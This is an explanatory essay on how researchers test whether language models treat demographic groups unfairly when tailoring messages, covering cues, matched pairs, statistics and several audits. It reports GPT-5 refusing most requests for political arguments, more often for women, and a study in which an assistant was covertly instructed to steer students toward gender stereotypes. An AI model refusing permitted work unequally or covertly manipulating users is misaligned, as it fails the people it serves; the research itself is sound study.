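# Fairness tests for text tailored to demographic groups

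## How text is tailored to a group and how its fairness is tested

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can write versions of one message for different audiences. An advertiser, a health agency or a political campaign names the audience, and the model adjusts the wording. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) reported that by October 2026 US campaigns were experimenting with AI text messages, sometimes to persuade voters. The technical name for tailoring text to a group is demographic conditioning, which means generating text from an input that states or implies a person's age, gender, ethnicity or similar attribute.

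A model that tailors a message to a group may change more than it needs to make the message relevant. It might give men orders and women reassurance, or rely on stereotypes about old people. To test for fairness, researchers generate text for two or more groups, measure how the texts differ, and check whether the difference is larger than chance would produce. They call a measured difference a disparity, and they disagree about whether a disparity is also unfair.

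*Who Gets Which Message?* (Islam, 2026) audits climate messages written by three models released in 2024. Its basic prompt defines clean energy as renewable and sustainable energy and contains an instruction to write a 50-word message encouraging a given age group and gender to adopt it. The prompts for women and men in the "Senior (65+)" group differ by one word, "Female" or "Male". With a version of the prompt that also named a region and a theme, Mistral-Large-2.1 wrote "Your grandkids and wallet will thank you" for older women and "You'll save cash for fishing trips" for older men. Both messages are pushy and about money, but one mentions grandchildren and the other fishing. It is hard to tell by eye whether anything is wrong here, and the two prompts may also have named different regions or themes.

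### How the attribute reaches the model

A demographic cue is the part of the input that carries the attribute, and a label such as "Female" is the most explicit kind. Chatbots often receive no such label, but a user's name can also serve as a cue because models have learned statistical associations between names and gender or ethnicity. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024), a study from ChatGPT's developer OpenAI, lists the ways a chatbot can get a user's name. The chatbot Pi asks every user for a first name. ChatGPT users can enter their name in a standing profile, paste in a résumé that includes it, or mention it once and have the memory feature store it. At the time of the study, ChatGPT had the user's name in about 15% of chats.

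Memory has since come to include much more than names. OpenAI's help page *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* distinguishes details the user explicitly asked ChatGPT to keep from information it draws from past chats. OpenAI's 2026 product announcement *Dreaming* describes a background process that goes through many conversations and writes a profile of the user without being asked. The cue can now be a whole page about the user's life, which can change how a model reasons. When *The Personalization Trap* (2025) put user profiles into the memory of 15 models, scores on emotional understanding shifted significantly in 11 of them, almost always downwards.

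A model can also guess a user's demographics. Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025), in *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, found that markers of race, gender and age in a user's writing changed the answers to questions about medicine, law, politics, benefits and salaries. *DAIQ* (2025) documents models inferring the asker's demographics from a question alone. Models also infer identity from stereotyped interests, and *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025) found that for some groups the guess persisted even after the user had opened the conversation by stating a different identity. At least one company acts on such guesses deliberately. OpenAI began estimating which accounts belong to people under 18 in January 2026, as Panzer (2026) reported in *OpenAI Rolls Out Age Prediction for ChatGPT Users*. According to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, the system may look at the topics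 a user raises, the times of day they log on and the age of the account, and it can overrule the date of birth the user gave. Its purpose is to protect teenagers, not to persuade them, but it still treats users differently based on an inferred attribute.

Until recently, test designers mostly picked one cue to signal a user's group and assumed that any other would have given the same result. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, tested this assumption with 14.8 million advice questions whose answers should not depend on race or gender. They signalled the user's race in four ways: a first name, an explicit label, an earlier conversation, and African American dialect. For each cue, they measured how much the answers changed from those given with no cue. These changes correlated fairly well between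 names and labels, at 0.84, but at only 0.49 between dialect and the other cues. The choice of cue mattered more than the choice of race. Changes for Black and White users under the same cue correlated at 0.98, compared with 0.66 for the same group under different cues. In eight of the nine combinations of task and model, at least two cues led to opposite conclusions about which race fared better.

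Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026), in *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, ran a similar comparison of six cues across seven models and got correlations between 0.91 and 0.96. They correlated the answers themselves, and a question about a well-paid job gets a high salary under any cue. Tonneau and colleagues subtracted that shared part first, so the higher correlations are probably no more reassuring than theirs. When Weeber and colleagues measured gaps between groups, their cues also gave different results. An explicit statement in the user's message produced significant gaps in 20 of 24 comparisons, real past conversations in 9, and a name in the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) in 1. So the right cue to test is the one that the deployed system will receive. For the clean-energy message that is the explicit label, because a campaign would type a label.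 The same label is a poor substitute when testing a chatbot that has only a name and some old chats.

### Whose attribute it is

Dinan, Fan and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Dimensional Gender Bias Classification*, distinguish the gender of the person speaking, the person spoken to, and the person spoken about. These leave different traces in text. A classifier they trained on speakers' gender identified gender correctly 78% of the time for speakers and 47% of the time for the people being discussed.

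Generated text can involve a user who requests it, a recipient who reads it, and a subject whom it describes. Eloundou and colleagues give an example in which these are all different people: Lakisha asks a chatbot for a letter recommending Emily for a job at Harvard. To test fairness to Lakisha, which they call first-person fairness, a tester changes the stored user name and leaves the request alone. To test fairness to Emily, the tester changes the name in the request. To test fairness to the people at Harvard who will read the letter, the tester changes the description of the reader and keeps both names the same.

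In the clean-energy case, the attribute belongs to the recipient, and the user is whoever works for the campaign. A careful tester keeps the user's details constant or leaves them out, since a stored profile could otherwise affect every message. The user and recipient can also be the same person, as when a 70-year-old woman asks a chatbot whether to buy solar panels. She can check what the system has stored about her and correct it. If she instead received a campaign text, she could do neither, and she would not see the version sent to a male neighbor.

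### The parts of a test

A test starts with a grid of prompts that pairs every audience with every combination of the other factors, such as stance and theme, so that messages for women do not happen to be mostly about health and messages for men mostly about money. Islam's simpler grid crossed two genders, four age groups and two stances, which made 16 prompts, or 48 messages from three models. The larger grid added five US regions and eleven themes (five for fossil fuels, six for clean energy), which made 440 prompts per model and 1,320 messages in all.

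The tester draws matched pairs from the grid. Each pair consists of two inputs that are identical except for the demographic cue, together with their outputs. A follow-up paper, *When Objectives and Evaluators Disagree* (Islam, 2026), represents this as G(x, a) and G(x, b), where G is the model, x is everything held fixed, and a and b are the two audiences. The 1,320 messages yield 660 such pairs for gender. A matched pair shows a difference associated with the label in this set-up, but Islam states that it does not by itself establish fairness in the causal sense.

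A single pair of outputs is weak evidence of bias, because a chatbot can give different answers to the same prompt. Eloundou and colleagues give the example of a request for "ECE" projects, which ChatGPT sometimes interprets as early childhood education and sometimes as engineering. If it picks each reading half the time for everybody, a quarter of all pairs will give education to the woman and engineering to the man, which looks like stereotyping even though the names had no influence. Another quarter will do the reverse. Testers can account for this by generating repeatedly and measuring the same-cue baseline, the difference between two outputs for the same group from the same prompt. If ten messages for older women differ among themselves as much as they differ from ten messages for older men, the comparison gives no evidence that gender affected the text. Weeber and colleagues drew three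 responses per prompt. Islam's larger grid has only one message per prompt and model, so it relies on variation across themes and regions instead of repeats. That is enough to estimate an average over the whole grid but not to judge any single prompt.

Researchers then score each text or pair. The score can be a word count, a trained classifier's output, a human rating, or the verdict of a judge model, which is a language model that scores or compares other models' outputs. Islam's Persuasion Bias Index (PBI) scores a single message by adding up its agentic verbs, expressed certainty and commands. Whoever judges the texts should not see which text went to which group. When Eloundou and colleagues revealed the groups to their judge model, it labelled nearly every difference a harmful stereotype, and often did so again after they swapped the groups.

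### Reading the numbers

Suppose a tester has 100 messages for older men and 100 for older women, with average PBI scores of 0.50 and 0.30 (invented figures). The **mean difference** is 0.20. Another 200 messages would give a slightly different figure, and the **standard error** estimates how much the difference typically varies between such batches. The standard error depends on the spread and number of scores. With a standard deviation of 0.8 in each group, it is the square root of (0.8²/100 + 0.8²/100), or about 0.11. The **t-statistic** is the difference divided by its standard error, here about 1.8. This is a little short of the value of roughly 2 that researchers usually require before they rule out chance.

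With 400 messages per group, the standard error halves and t rises to 3.5, though the messages are no more different than before. A **standardised effect size** avoids this problem by dividing the difference by the standard deviation of the scores, which gives 0.20/0.8 = 0.25 at either sample size. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen message for a man would outscore a randomly chosen message for a woman about 57% of the time. Islam's audit measures bias in formality by the t-statistic, which depends on both the size of the gap and the amount of text sampled.

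Matching messages in pairs can make the comparison more precise. If economy messages are forceful for everyone and health messages gentle for everyone, subtracting within each pair removes that shared variation. In the invented example, a correlation of 0.5 between the two halves of a pair would lower the standard error to 0.08 and raise t to 2.5. Welch's test, which the audit used for gender gaps in PBI, treats the groups as separate samples and so misses this gain in precision. Age comparisons need extra care because four messages from one context produce six pairs that reuse the same texts. Islam's follow-up therefore treats the 330 contexts as independent, rather than the 1,980 pairs.

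The usual measure for single words or categories of words is the **odds ratio**. In Islam's example, "driven" appears 25 times among 500 adjectives written for men and 10 times among 600 written for women. The odds of "driven" against any other adjective are 25 to 475 for men and 10 to 590 for women. The ratio of the two odds is about 2.9 after adding 1 to every count, which avoids dividing by zero when a word never appears (the paper prints 2.47, apparently an error). A ratio of 1 would mean no difference. The ratio varies widely for rare words, and Islam did not run t-tests on the 48-message set because the numbers were too small to be stable.

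Last, a test needs a decision rule, preferably fixed before the results are in. Weeber and colleagues first tested whether any of the groups differed, and looked for which ones only if they did, with a 1% threshold for each test. Eight tasks, three attributes and six cues made 144 initial tests, so one or two would come out positive by chance even if no groups differed. With more than ten million responses, even a trivial gap can be statistically significant. A sensible rule therefore also sets a minimum size for a gap to count, which the tester has to choose by judging what is unfair, because no statistic can supply it.

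### Four views of what is unfair

On the strictest view, any systematic difference in force or tone between messages to matched audiences is unfair, whatever the reason, as when a man and a woman get different clean-energy messages. Others object only to harmful differences, such as a worse answer for one group or a demeaning stereotype, and would accept the fishing trips and the grandkids. A third camp objects only to unwarranted differences. For them, a message about heating bills may press older women harder if they do live on smaller pensions in that region, but not on the mere assumption that they do. The remaining view judges fairness by whether one group of readers ends up more swayed, or worse informed, than the other, regardless of how similar the messages are.

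## The case for equal treatment of matched audiences

On the equal-treatment view, if two requests for a message differ only in the audience's gender or age, the average scores for tone and force should be the same for both audiences over many repetitions. Single messages may differ by chance. A stricter version applies the same standard to each theme and stance separately, because a model could write more forcefully to women about health and to men about money, and the overall averages could still be equal.

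*Once Upon a Bias* (Muthukumarana, Godaliyadda and colleagues, 2026), a study of bedtime stories, argues that when a request leaves a child's interests open, changing the child's gender should not systematically restrict the abilities, activities and roles in the stories. A parent who asks for a story for a daughter has not told the model whether she enjoys astronomy or looking after animals, and replacing "daughter" with "son" adds no information about the child's interests. The same reasoning applies to a clean-energy message. The label "Female" does not indicate whether this reader likes plain instructions or gentle suggestions. Even if women on average preferred one of them, a model that acted on the average would use the wrong tone for every woman who preferred the other.

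### Harm by repetition

The case rests mostly on how small differences add up across many texts. In Muthukumarana and colleagues' stories, agentic words (words for initiative, assertion and achievement) made up 34.9 of every 1,000 words for sons and 32.1 for daughters. In a 150-word story, the difference is less than half a word, which no parent could notice. But a child who heard one such story every night for a year would hear about 1,910 agentic words as a son and 1,760 as a daughter. The same child would hear about 2,520 communal words, which express warmth and connection, as a son and 2,700 as a daughter. A woman who receives a campaign text could not notice a difference either, because she never sees the version for men.

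A human copywriter with old-fashioned ideas about women affects a few clients' messages, and another copywriter may have the opposite bias. A popular language model writes for thousands of organisations at once, so any bias it has pushes all their messages in the same direction.

Gendered wording can also spread from a model into what people write themselves. In *Contaminated Collaboration*, Hossain, Rabbi and colleagues (2026) asked 123 students to write a career plan for a fictional undergraduate. Each student received one of four biographies, in either a male or a female version that differed only in the name and pronouns. Some students worked alone, some with a neutral AI assistant, and some with an assistant secretly instructed to steer men and women towards stereotypical jobs. A classifier measured the share of agentic sentences in each plan. Among students who worked alone, this share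 was 12 percentage points higher in plans about men. The gap was 24 points with the biased assistant and 3 with the neutral one. The biased assistant widened the gap by making the plans about women less agentic, and hardly changed the plans about men.

This is good evidence that people absorb a model's slant, but the slant was extreme. The biased assistant's own essays differed by 1.9 standard deviations between men and women, several times more than the gaps in certainty found in ordinary targeted messages. We don't know whether people also absorb a slight slant. Muthukumarana and colleagues state that their results do not establish psychological harm to children. The harm premise is therefore plausible but mostly untested, and it is the weakest part of the case.

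The view is practical to apply because a tester needs only matched pairs and a measure, and doesn't have to decide first what counts as harm or which tone is better. Researchers used this method before they turned to targeted persuasion. In 2023, for *"Kelly is a Warm Person, Joseph is a Role Model"*, Wan, Pu and colleagues had language models write reference letters from biographies with the genders swapped. According to Hossain and colleagues' summary, the letters portrayed men as more agentic and women as more communal.

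### Climate messages from three models

Islam took several word lists from the reference-letter study and applied them to messages that address a reader. The audit covered OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama-3.3 and Mistral AI's Mistral-Large-2.1. Each prompt fixed the stance, so the audit never compared a solar message for women with a drilling message for men.

The 48 messages from standalone prompts, which gave only the audience and the stance, are too few to show much. The odds ratio for agentic words in messages aimed at men, compared with those aimed at women, was about 4 for GPT-4o and Mistral and 1.4 for Llama. But several categories have exactly the same ratio within a model. In GPT-4o's messages, it is 1.14 both for communal words and for superlatives such as "outstanding". The categories with matching ratios probably had the same tiny number of words, or none.

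The 1,320 context-rich messages, whose prompts also named a theme and a US region, include 220 per gender for each model. Islam scored each message for certainty on a scale from −1 (all relevant words are hedges, such as "might" or "could") to 1 (all are firm, such as "will" or "must"). The PBI combines this score with measures of agentic verbs and commands. In the table, p is the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if gender made no difference.

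| Model | Certainty: women / men | PBI: women / men | Formality: more formal to |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −0.19 / −0.06 (p = 0.0003) | 0.33 / 0.56 (p = 0.002) | women, not significant (p = 0.08) |
| Llama-3.3 | −0.32 / −0.18 (p = 0.003) | −0.01 / 0.12 (p = 0.03) | women (p = 0.001) |
| Mistral-Large-2.1 | −0.26 / −0.14 (p = 0.004) | 0.17 / 0.23 (p = 0.41) | women, not significant (p = 0.41) |

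The certainty result is the most solid. All the averages are below zero, so the models hedged more often than not with everybody, but they hedged more with women. The standardised effect sizes are small but similar in all three models, at 0.28 to 0.35. Islam ran twelve gender tests on the PBI and its parts. A strict correction for twelve tests would require p below about 0.004. All three certainty gaps meet that threshold, but only GPT-4o's PBI gap does.

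Messages to men were more forceful in some respects but not all. All three models gave women slightly more commands, though the difference was significant only for Mistral, which averaged about 2.3 per message for women and 2.1 for men. GPT-4o used more agentic verbs for men (p = 0.04), while the other two models showed no reliable difference. The text around the commands used "could" more often and "will" less often in messages to women. These results support at most half of the stereotype that men get orders and women get reassurance.

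Islam also ran an emotion classifier on messages about two themes, future generations and support for climate policy. The classifier scores each message from 0 to 1 in each of 28 categories. Llama's messages about future generations scored 0.31 for caring when they addressed women and 0.15 when they addressed men. GPT-4o's messages on climate policy scored higher for approval when they addressed men (0.46 against 0.37) and higher for optimism when they addressed women (0.28 against 0.19). With three models and two themes there were 168 possible comparisons, so about eight would be significant at the usual 5% level by chance. Islam reports 25, which is too many to dismiss as noise, although many of the differences are tiny, such as a sadness score of 0.002 against 0.001.

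The lists of words most typical of each gender are harder to interpret. Llama's nouns include "guy", "dude" and "bro" for men and "lady", "belle" and "sister" for women. These are mostly ways of addressing the audience named in the prompt. GPT-4o's nouns fit gender stereotypes better, with "market", "trailblazer" and "adventure" for men and "comfort", "tradition" and "home" for women, although "grandkid" was more typical of its messages to men.

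The clearest difference by age is in formality. All three models wrote less formally to 18-to-24-year-olds than to each of the three older groups. Differences in persuasive force depended on the model. GPT-4o scored higher on the PBI for people aged 45 to 64 than for people over 65, at 0.57 against 0.34 (p = 0.03). Mistral showed the opposite pattern, at 0.10 against 0.32, but the difference narrowly missed significance (p = 0.055). Llama scored highest for people aged 45 to 64, but not significantly higher than for people over 65. A campaign that switched from GPT-4o to Mistral might therefore reverse which of these two groups received the more persuasive text, even with the same prompt.

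No model had its highest PBI for the youngest group, so these scores do not fit Islam's summary that messages to the young are more assertive. The published odds ratios for age-stereotyped words also cannot all be correct, because for GPT-4o they imply that each age group got a larger share of warmth words than the other three groups taken together.

### Everyday requests and political arguments

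Climate messages are a narrow basis for a general claim, and word counts are a crude measure of persuasion. *Analysing Differences in Persuasive Language in LLM-Generated Text* (Pauli, Barrett and colleagues, 2026) covers more topics and uses a broader measure. It used 150 requests for personal messages, such as asking a coworker to swap lunch shifts, and 150 requests for political arguments, such as the case for lowering the voting age to 16. Each request had a female and a male version. The message requests mentioned "my female coworker" or "my male coworker", and the argument requests said the text was for a female or male audience. Thirteen models from OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen team and the Allen Institute for AI answered in two or three sentences.

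The researchers compared the answers on 19 categories of persuasive language, which they drew from five sources:

- Aristotle's appeals to logic, credibility and emotion (logos, ethos and pathos)
- the psychologist Robert Cialdini's six principles of influence: reciprocity, commitment, liking, authority, scarcity and social proof
- agentic and communal orientation
- three goals of interaction: getting something done (instrumental), tending a relationship (relational), and protecting someone's self-image (identity)
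- five tones: direct, polite, formal, playful and affectionate

GPT-4o served as the judge model. For each category it gave a pair a score from −3 to 3, where a positive number means that the text it read first has more of the quality. Judge models tend to favour a text because of its position, so the researchers ran every comparison twice. Let s₁ be the score when the text for the woman comes first and s₂ the score when the text for the man does. The final score is

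s = (s₁ − s₂) / 2.

If the judge rates the woman's text as more affectionate both times, with s₁ = 2 and s₂ = −1, the result is 1.5. If the judge instead favors whichever text it reads first, with s₁ = s₂ = 1, the result is 0.

Averaging s over all the pairs gives D, the mean difference for one category, and a positive D means that women got more of it. A model's overall gender gap adds up the sizes of all 19 differences and ignores their signs:

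G = |D₁| + |D₂| + … + |D₁₉|.

G is useful for ranking models, but even a model that ignored gender completely would score above zero, because chance differences add up in G and never cancel. The judge was also instructed to avoid a score of 0 where possible and to pick out even minor differences, which makes gaps look larger. The main finding is that the gaps run in a consistent direction, and neither problem would produce that.

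Across all the models, texts for women tended to be more affectionate, polite, communal and relational, and relied more on liking and appeals to emotion. Texts for men tended to be more direct, agentic and instrumental, with more appeals to logic. In messages asking a friend for a charity donation, Llama 3.3 praised the woman's "generosity and compassion" and addressed the man as "someone I respect". Its argument against a carbon tax cited grocery bills and single mothers in the version for women, and job losses in male-dominated industries in the version for men. On personal messages, the gap between texts for women and men was significantly larger for GPT-5 than for the older GPT-4.1.

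The set-up may have encouraged some of this. The instructions described each model as a rhetorician skilled at persuading different target groups, and the argument requests asked for a text aimed at one gender. The personal messages are a fairer test because they mention the coworker's gender only in passing, and the same pattern appeared there. Gender also changed the texts more consistently than the sender's motives did. When the researchers varied whether the sender's motive was noble or ignoble, the judge found no difference in any category for 23% of Llama 3.3's message pairs, compared with 6% when they varied gender.

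### Refusals and languages

No model refused to write a personal message, but GPT-5 refused 77% of requests for political arguments, GPT-5 mini 59% and Claude Opus 4.1 43%. Pauli and colleagues dropped these three from the political half of the study, so its results don't cover the models that refused most often. They also removed ten requests so that they could compare the remaining ten models on the same 140.

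GPT-5 refused 85% of the requests for arguments aimed at women and 69% of those for arguments aimed at men. With 150 requests for each gender, that difference is well beyond chance, while Claude's gap of 46% to 40% could easily be luck. On the equal-treatment view, GPT-5's unequal refusals are a disparity as much as any difference in tone, and a test that scores only completed texts would miss them.

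To see whether the pattern holds outside English, the researchers kept the requests in English but had GPT-5 mini answer in 15 other languages. The differences mostly ran in the same direction. The gap was larger in Chinese than in any other language except English, and its size did not correlate with gender inequality in the countries where each language is spoken. The researchers tested only one model, so these results may not hold for others.

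### Can the judge be trusted?

A judge model might share the stereotypes it is meant to detect. It might, for example, rate a text as warmer just because it contains the word "ladies". Pauli and colleagues ran several checks, mostly on Llama 3.3's texts. They replaced the gendered words with neutral ones by hand and had the judge score the texts again. The new differences across the 19 categories correlated with the old ones at 0.99. This rules out a judge that reacts only to gendered words, but the judge could still infer the audience from the content, as in a text about single mothers. With Qwen2.5-72B as the judge, the correlations with the original results were 0.85 for messages and 0.81 for arguments.

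A word count showed the same pattern. In the political arguments written for women, "family" appeared 62 times and "innovation" twice, compared with 32 and 27 times in those written for men. For the other languages, the researchers translated the answers into English and repeated the scoring. The pattern across categories stayed much the same, but the size of the gap changed by about half for Vietnamese.

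The most informative check used human readers. Seven volunteers read the personal messages and eleven paid workers read the political arguments, without knowing which text was for whom. For each pair, they chose which text was warmer or more emotional and which was more direct or practical, rather than scoring 19 categories. Over the whole set, they chose the women's texts as warmer and the men's as more direct significantly more often. They often disagreed on individual pairs, with agreement as low as 0.09 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This supports the argument from scale rather well, because the difference was clear across 150 pairs even though readers who saw both versions could not reliably spot it in a single pair.

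### Newer models and other kinds of text

As of December 2026, newer models have superseded all those tested in the two audits. OpenAI, for example, has moved from GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 to the GPT-6 Astra series. Neither audit included a model released in 2026, so the audits' exact figures are not estimates for current systems.

The bedtime-story study, from November 2026, comes closer. Most of its 16 models are also from 2024 and 2025, but one, Claude Sonnet 4.6, is newer than any model Pauli and colleagues tested. Muthukumarana and colleagues combined the models with 35 countries of family origin, 12 storytellers such as a grandmother or a teacher, and two genders. They generated five stories for each combination and kept 62,873.

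In all five rounds, 15 of the 16 models showed the stereotype, using more agentic words relative to communal ones for sons. The difference was significant for 14 of them. The remaining model, a small one, produced too few valid stories to count. On average, the ratio of agentic to communal words was 16% higher for sons. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 it was about 49% higher, the largest gap in the study. Words for assertiveness were 19% more frequent for sons, and words for sociability were 14% less frequent.

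Human raters confirmed only part of this. In 50 pairs of stories, word counts for communal language correlated with the raters' judgements at 0.67, but those for agentic language correlated at only 0.25, which was not distinguishable from zero. The vocabulary clearly shifts, but it is less clear that sons get more active heroes. GPT-6 Astra's judgements also matched the human raters' only modestly, so human checks are still needed even with a newer judge model. A bedtime story is not an attempt to persuade, so the study shows that the stereotype persists in at least one newer model, but not how that model would write a campaign text.

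The pattern is not universal either. *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (2026) found no broad gender difference in agentic or communal words in German résumés written by language models. Hossain and colleagues' neutral assistant was Llama 3.3, which wrote different messages for men and women in the other two audits. When it wrote career plans alone, with instructions to rely only on the person's experience and skills, the gap was 2 percentage points and not significant. In both cases, the gender was that of the person the text described. A résumé or biography also gives the model facts to work from, whereas a bare audience label leaves it to rely on stereotypes. That may explain the difference, although no study has tested this directly.

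### Useful tailoring and unequal tone

The main objection to equal treatment is that it would forbid tailoring that helps people. A 70-year-old may well prefer to read about heating costs in retirement than about jobs in the solar industry, and Islam accepts that personalisation can make messages more relevant. According to the literature review in *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), messages that match a reader's personality or values can also be more effective than generic ones, and GPT-4 outperformed human debaters when it had demographic information about its opponent. The same review cites other large studies in which targeting added little to a strong generic prompt. Giving up demographic tailoring may therefore make little difference in many cases, but it would sometimes make messages less relevant or effective.

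Defenders of equal treatment can reply that this objection is about subject matter, and that a difference in tone needs its own justification. A reader's age may justify mentioning pensions, but it doesn't justify writing "could save" where a younger reader gets "will save". How certain a message sounds should depend on the evidence for its claims, and the evidence that solar panels cut bills is the same for every reader. A model that hedges more with women gives them a different impression of the same facts. The certainty gap in Islam's audit is therefore harder to defend than the differences in subject matter, such as fishing trips and grandchildren.

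The reply is weaker when the messages differ in warmth, because no fact about solar panels determines how affectionate a message should be, and some readers do like a friendlier tone. Here the defender must rely on the earlier point that a gender label is poor evidence of what a particular person likes. If a reader has said that she prefers a gentle style, the two requests no longer differ only in gender, and the rule does not apply. Muthukumarana and colleagues explicitly allow this kind of personalisation. Evidence that a tone works on women in general is different, because a more effective message may benefit the sender rather than the reader.

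Tone and subject matter are also hard to separate in practice. Llama's carbon-tax argument for women was more emotional partly because it was about single mothers. A tester can name the theme in the prompt, as Islam did, but the model still chooses the details. A test that allows differences in content will therefore allow some differences in emotion too, while forbidding both would remove some of the relevance that tailoring is meant to provide.

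Another difficulty is that a model can treat matched audiences equally at any level of pressure. It would pass the test if it frightened every reader equally, or if it raised the pressure on women to match the pressure on men. A supporter of equal treatment can add a separate limit on how hard a message may push anyone, but that limit cannot be determined by comparing matched pairs.

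## The case for counting only harmful differences

Almost any model will fail an equal-treatment test if the test uses enough text. When Eloundou and colleagues compared ChatGPT's answers to 100,000 requests under female and male names, their judge model rated the answer for the female name as more positive and encouraging in 50.3% of pairs, with ties counted as half. That gap was statistically significant, but hardly anyone would call it unfair.

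On the harm-based view, a test should count only worse answers and harmful stereotypes. Supporters argue that most differences between two outputs are due to chance, and that some of the rest help the user. Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge a simple argument against any difference based on names, which is that a name does not reliably reveal a person's gender or race. They also see a case for demographic personalisation where it makes the answer more useful to the average user. A harm-based test lets a developer start with the cases that nearly everyone objects to, without first deciding whether such personalisation is acceptable.

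### Real requests under different names

Most earlier research on algorithmic fairness tested decisions about other people, such as who gets a loan or a job interview. Eloundou and colleagues checked whether such tests could substitute for tests of fairness to the user. They mixed 18,900 decision-making prompts from a public dataset with 18,900 real chats, and had an algorithm sort the mixture into two clusters of similar texts. The clusters separated the two sources at a rate of 99.7%. We therefore can't assume that a model which treats loan applicants equally also treats its users equally.

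The main study used English messages that ChatGPT Plus subscribers sent up to January 2024, with personal information removed. GPT-4o sorted the messages into nine domains, such as employment and travel, and 66 tasks, such as writing a cover letter or debugging code. About 30% of the messages fitted one of these tasks, and the final collection held 1.1 million messages.

The researchers replayed only the first message of each chat, because a different first reply might have changed what the user wrote next. For each message, they generated new answers under two random names from each group, which gave four pairs to compare. The gender test used the 15 most common female and 15 most common male names among US births since 1960. The race tests used 320 names associated with Asian, Black, Hispanic and White people, and compared only names of the same gender.

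GPT-4o then rated the answers from 1 to 5 on nine quality criteria, including accuracy, clarity and tone, and compared pairs of answers for harmful stereotypes. In a separate analysis, it looked for any recurring difference, such as simpler language for one group. The researchers call these "axes of difference" and count them as harm only if a further check finds them harmful.

### The net score

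In the stereotype test, the judge is shown the request and both answers, but not who received which. It decides whether giving the first answer to a woman and the second to a man would be a harmful stereotype, whether the reverse would be, or whether neither would. Its instructions are to choose "neither" for minor differences. It judges every pair in both orders.

Chance alone can produce pairs that look stereotyped, as in the "ECE" example. Suppose that women get the education reading in a share *a* of their answers and men in a share *b*, and that the judge objects whenever a woman gets education and a man gets engineering. The forward rate is the share of pairs that fit the stereotype, and the reverse rate is the share that fit its opposite:

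forward rate = a(1 − b)

reverse rate = b(1 − a)

net score = a(1 − b) − b(1 − a) = a − b

If both groups get a 50/50 mix, both rates are 25% and the net score is zero. If women get education 60% of the time and men 40%, the rates are 36% and 16%, and the net score is 0.20, which equals the gap between the groups. The subtraction therefore corrects for chance, as a same-cue baseline would. A model's score is its average net score over all requests.

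Chance mattered less in the actual results than this example suggests. Across the 66 tasks, reverse stereotypes in GPT-4o mini's answers were only about a tenth as common as forward ones. If chance had produced most of the flagged pairs, the two rates would have been nearly equal. The judge flagged few pairs, but the name seems to have caused the difference in most of them.

### Results from 2024

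The study covered six models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to o1-preview, all since superseded. Eloundou and colleagues tested answer quality for GPT-4o mini, the most widely used of the six, and found no significant difference by gender or race. In random chats, the net rate of harmful gender stereotypes was below 0.1% for every model. The rate was highest for open-ended tasks, especially writing stories. GPT-3.5 Turbo exceeded 2% on stories, while every other model stayed below 1% on every task. Racial stereotypes generally scored lower than gender stereotypes, with exceptions such as restaurant recommendations, where a model might suggest an Asian restaurant to a user with an Asian-sounding name.

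The researchers also tested four of the models before reinforcement learning, the late stage of training that rewards a model for preferred answers. On 19 tasks, most of them chosen because they showed bias, stereotype rates were roughly 3 to 12 times lower in the finished models than in the earlier versions. For example, one prompt was only "44:4". The earlier version of GPT-4o mini answered a user named Melissa that it was a ratio of adults to infants, and one named Anthony that it had to do with chromosomes and genetic algorithms. The finished model answered both that 44 divided by 4 is 11.

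Tasks with high stereotype rates when the name came from ChatGPT's memory also had high rates when it came from custom instructions, the user's standing profile. The paper gives the correlation as 0.97 in one place and 0.94 in another. The rates were about twice as high with memory. The model receives custom instructions with a note that the profile is irrelevant to 99% of requests, which may explain the lower rates. A developer who tested only custom instructions would have ranked the tasks in nearly the same order but found only about half the rate of stereotyping that occurred with memory.

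### Later tests

OpenAI has since routinely included a version of this test in its system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models. In the April 2026 card for GPT-5.5, the user opens with a greeting that includes a name, such as Ashley or Brian, and then asks for something like a fairytale. The test has more than 600 prompts, chosen because GPT-4o mini gave unusually biased answers to them. Since the prompts are meant to be ten times harder than ordinary traffic, OpenAI divides the result by ten.

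The published scores are 0.0128 for GPT-5.1, 0.0100 for GPT-5.2, 0.0088 for GPT-5.4 and 0.0112 for GPT-5.5. OpenAI describes GPT-5.5 as on a par with GPT-5.1 and within the confidence intervals of the other two, so there is no clear trend. Before the division by ten, the scores correspond to about 9 to 13 net stereotyped pairs per 100 hard requests. After it, they are still around ten times the 0.1% ceiling from 2024. This suggests that dividing by ten is a poor way to estimate the rate in ordinary use. It doesn't necessarily mean that the models got worse, because the prompts are different and the name now comes up in the conversation itself.

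OpenAI's July 2026 card for GPT-5.6 describes the same procedure, still with GPT-4o as the judge. Both cards cover only male and female names, so they give no update on race. Prompts that drew stereotyped responses from GPT-4o mini in 2024 may also fail to reveal stereotypes peculiar to newer models.

Evidence from outside OpenAI is mixed. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) describes a replication by Vohra and Ravikiran, who fixed their analysis in advance and tested hiring, lending and medical triage with applications that differed only by name. None of their 36 planned comparisons remained significant after correction for multiple tests. Asking the model to rank applicants instead of rating them affected the results about as much as changing the names did. These findings fit the view that many reported disparities are noise or products of the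 test design. The same paper also cites name studies that found systematic disadvantages, including advice that was least favourable for Black women across 42 prompt templates. These studies all concern decisions or advice about a named person, so they are only indirect evidence about how a chatbot treats its users.

*HALF* (2025), a benchmark of eight models on 12 datasets, extends the focus on harm by weighting bias according to how much damage it could do. Bias in the most serious applications counts three times as much as bias in the mildest class, which includes news summaries and general-purpose chatbots. The justification for the low weight is that users of these systems usually have other sources of information and understand the system's limits. That is reasonable for someone chatting with an assistant, but much less so for a woman who receives a campaign text without knowing that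 a model wrote it for women her age.

### Judges that see too much harm

A harm test depends on its judge more than an equal-treatment test does, because the judge has to decide whether differences are harmful as well as whether they exist. GPT-4o over-reported harm when it could see which group had received which answer. Hiding the groups reduced this, because GPT-4o then had to work out which assignment of answers to groups would match a stereotype before it could report harm.

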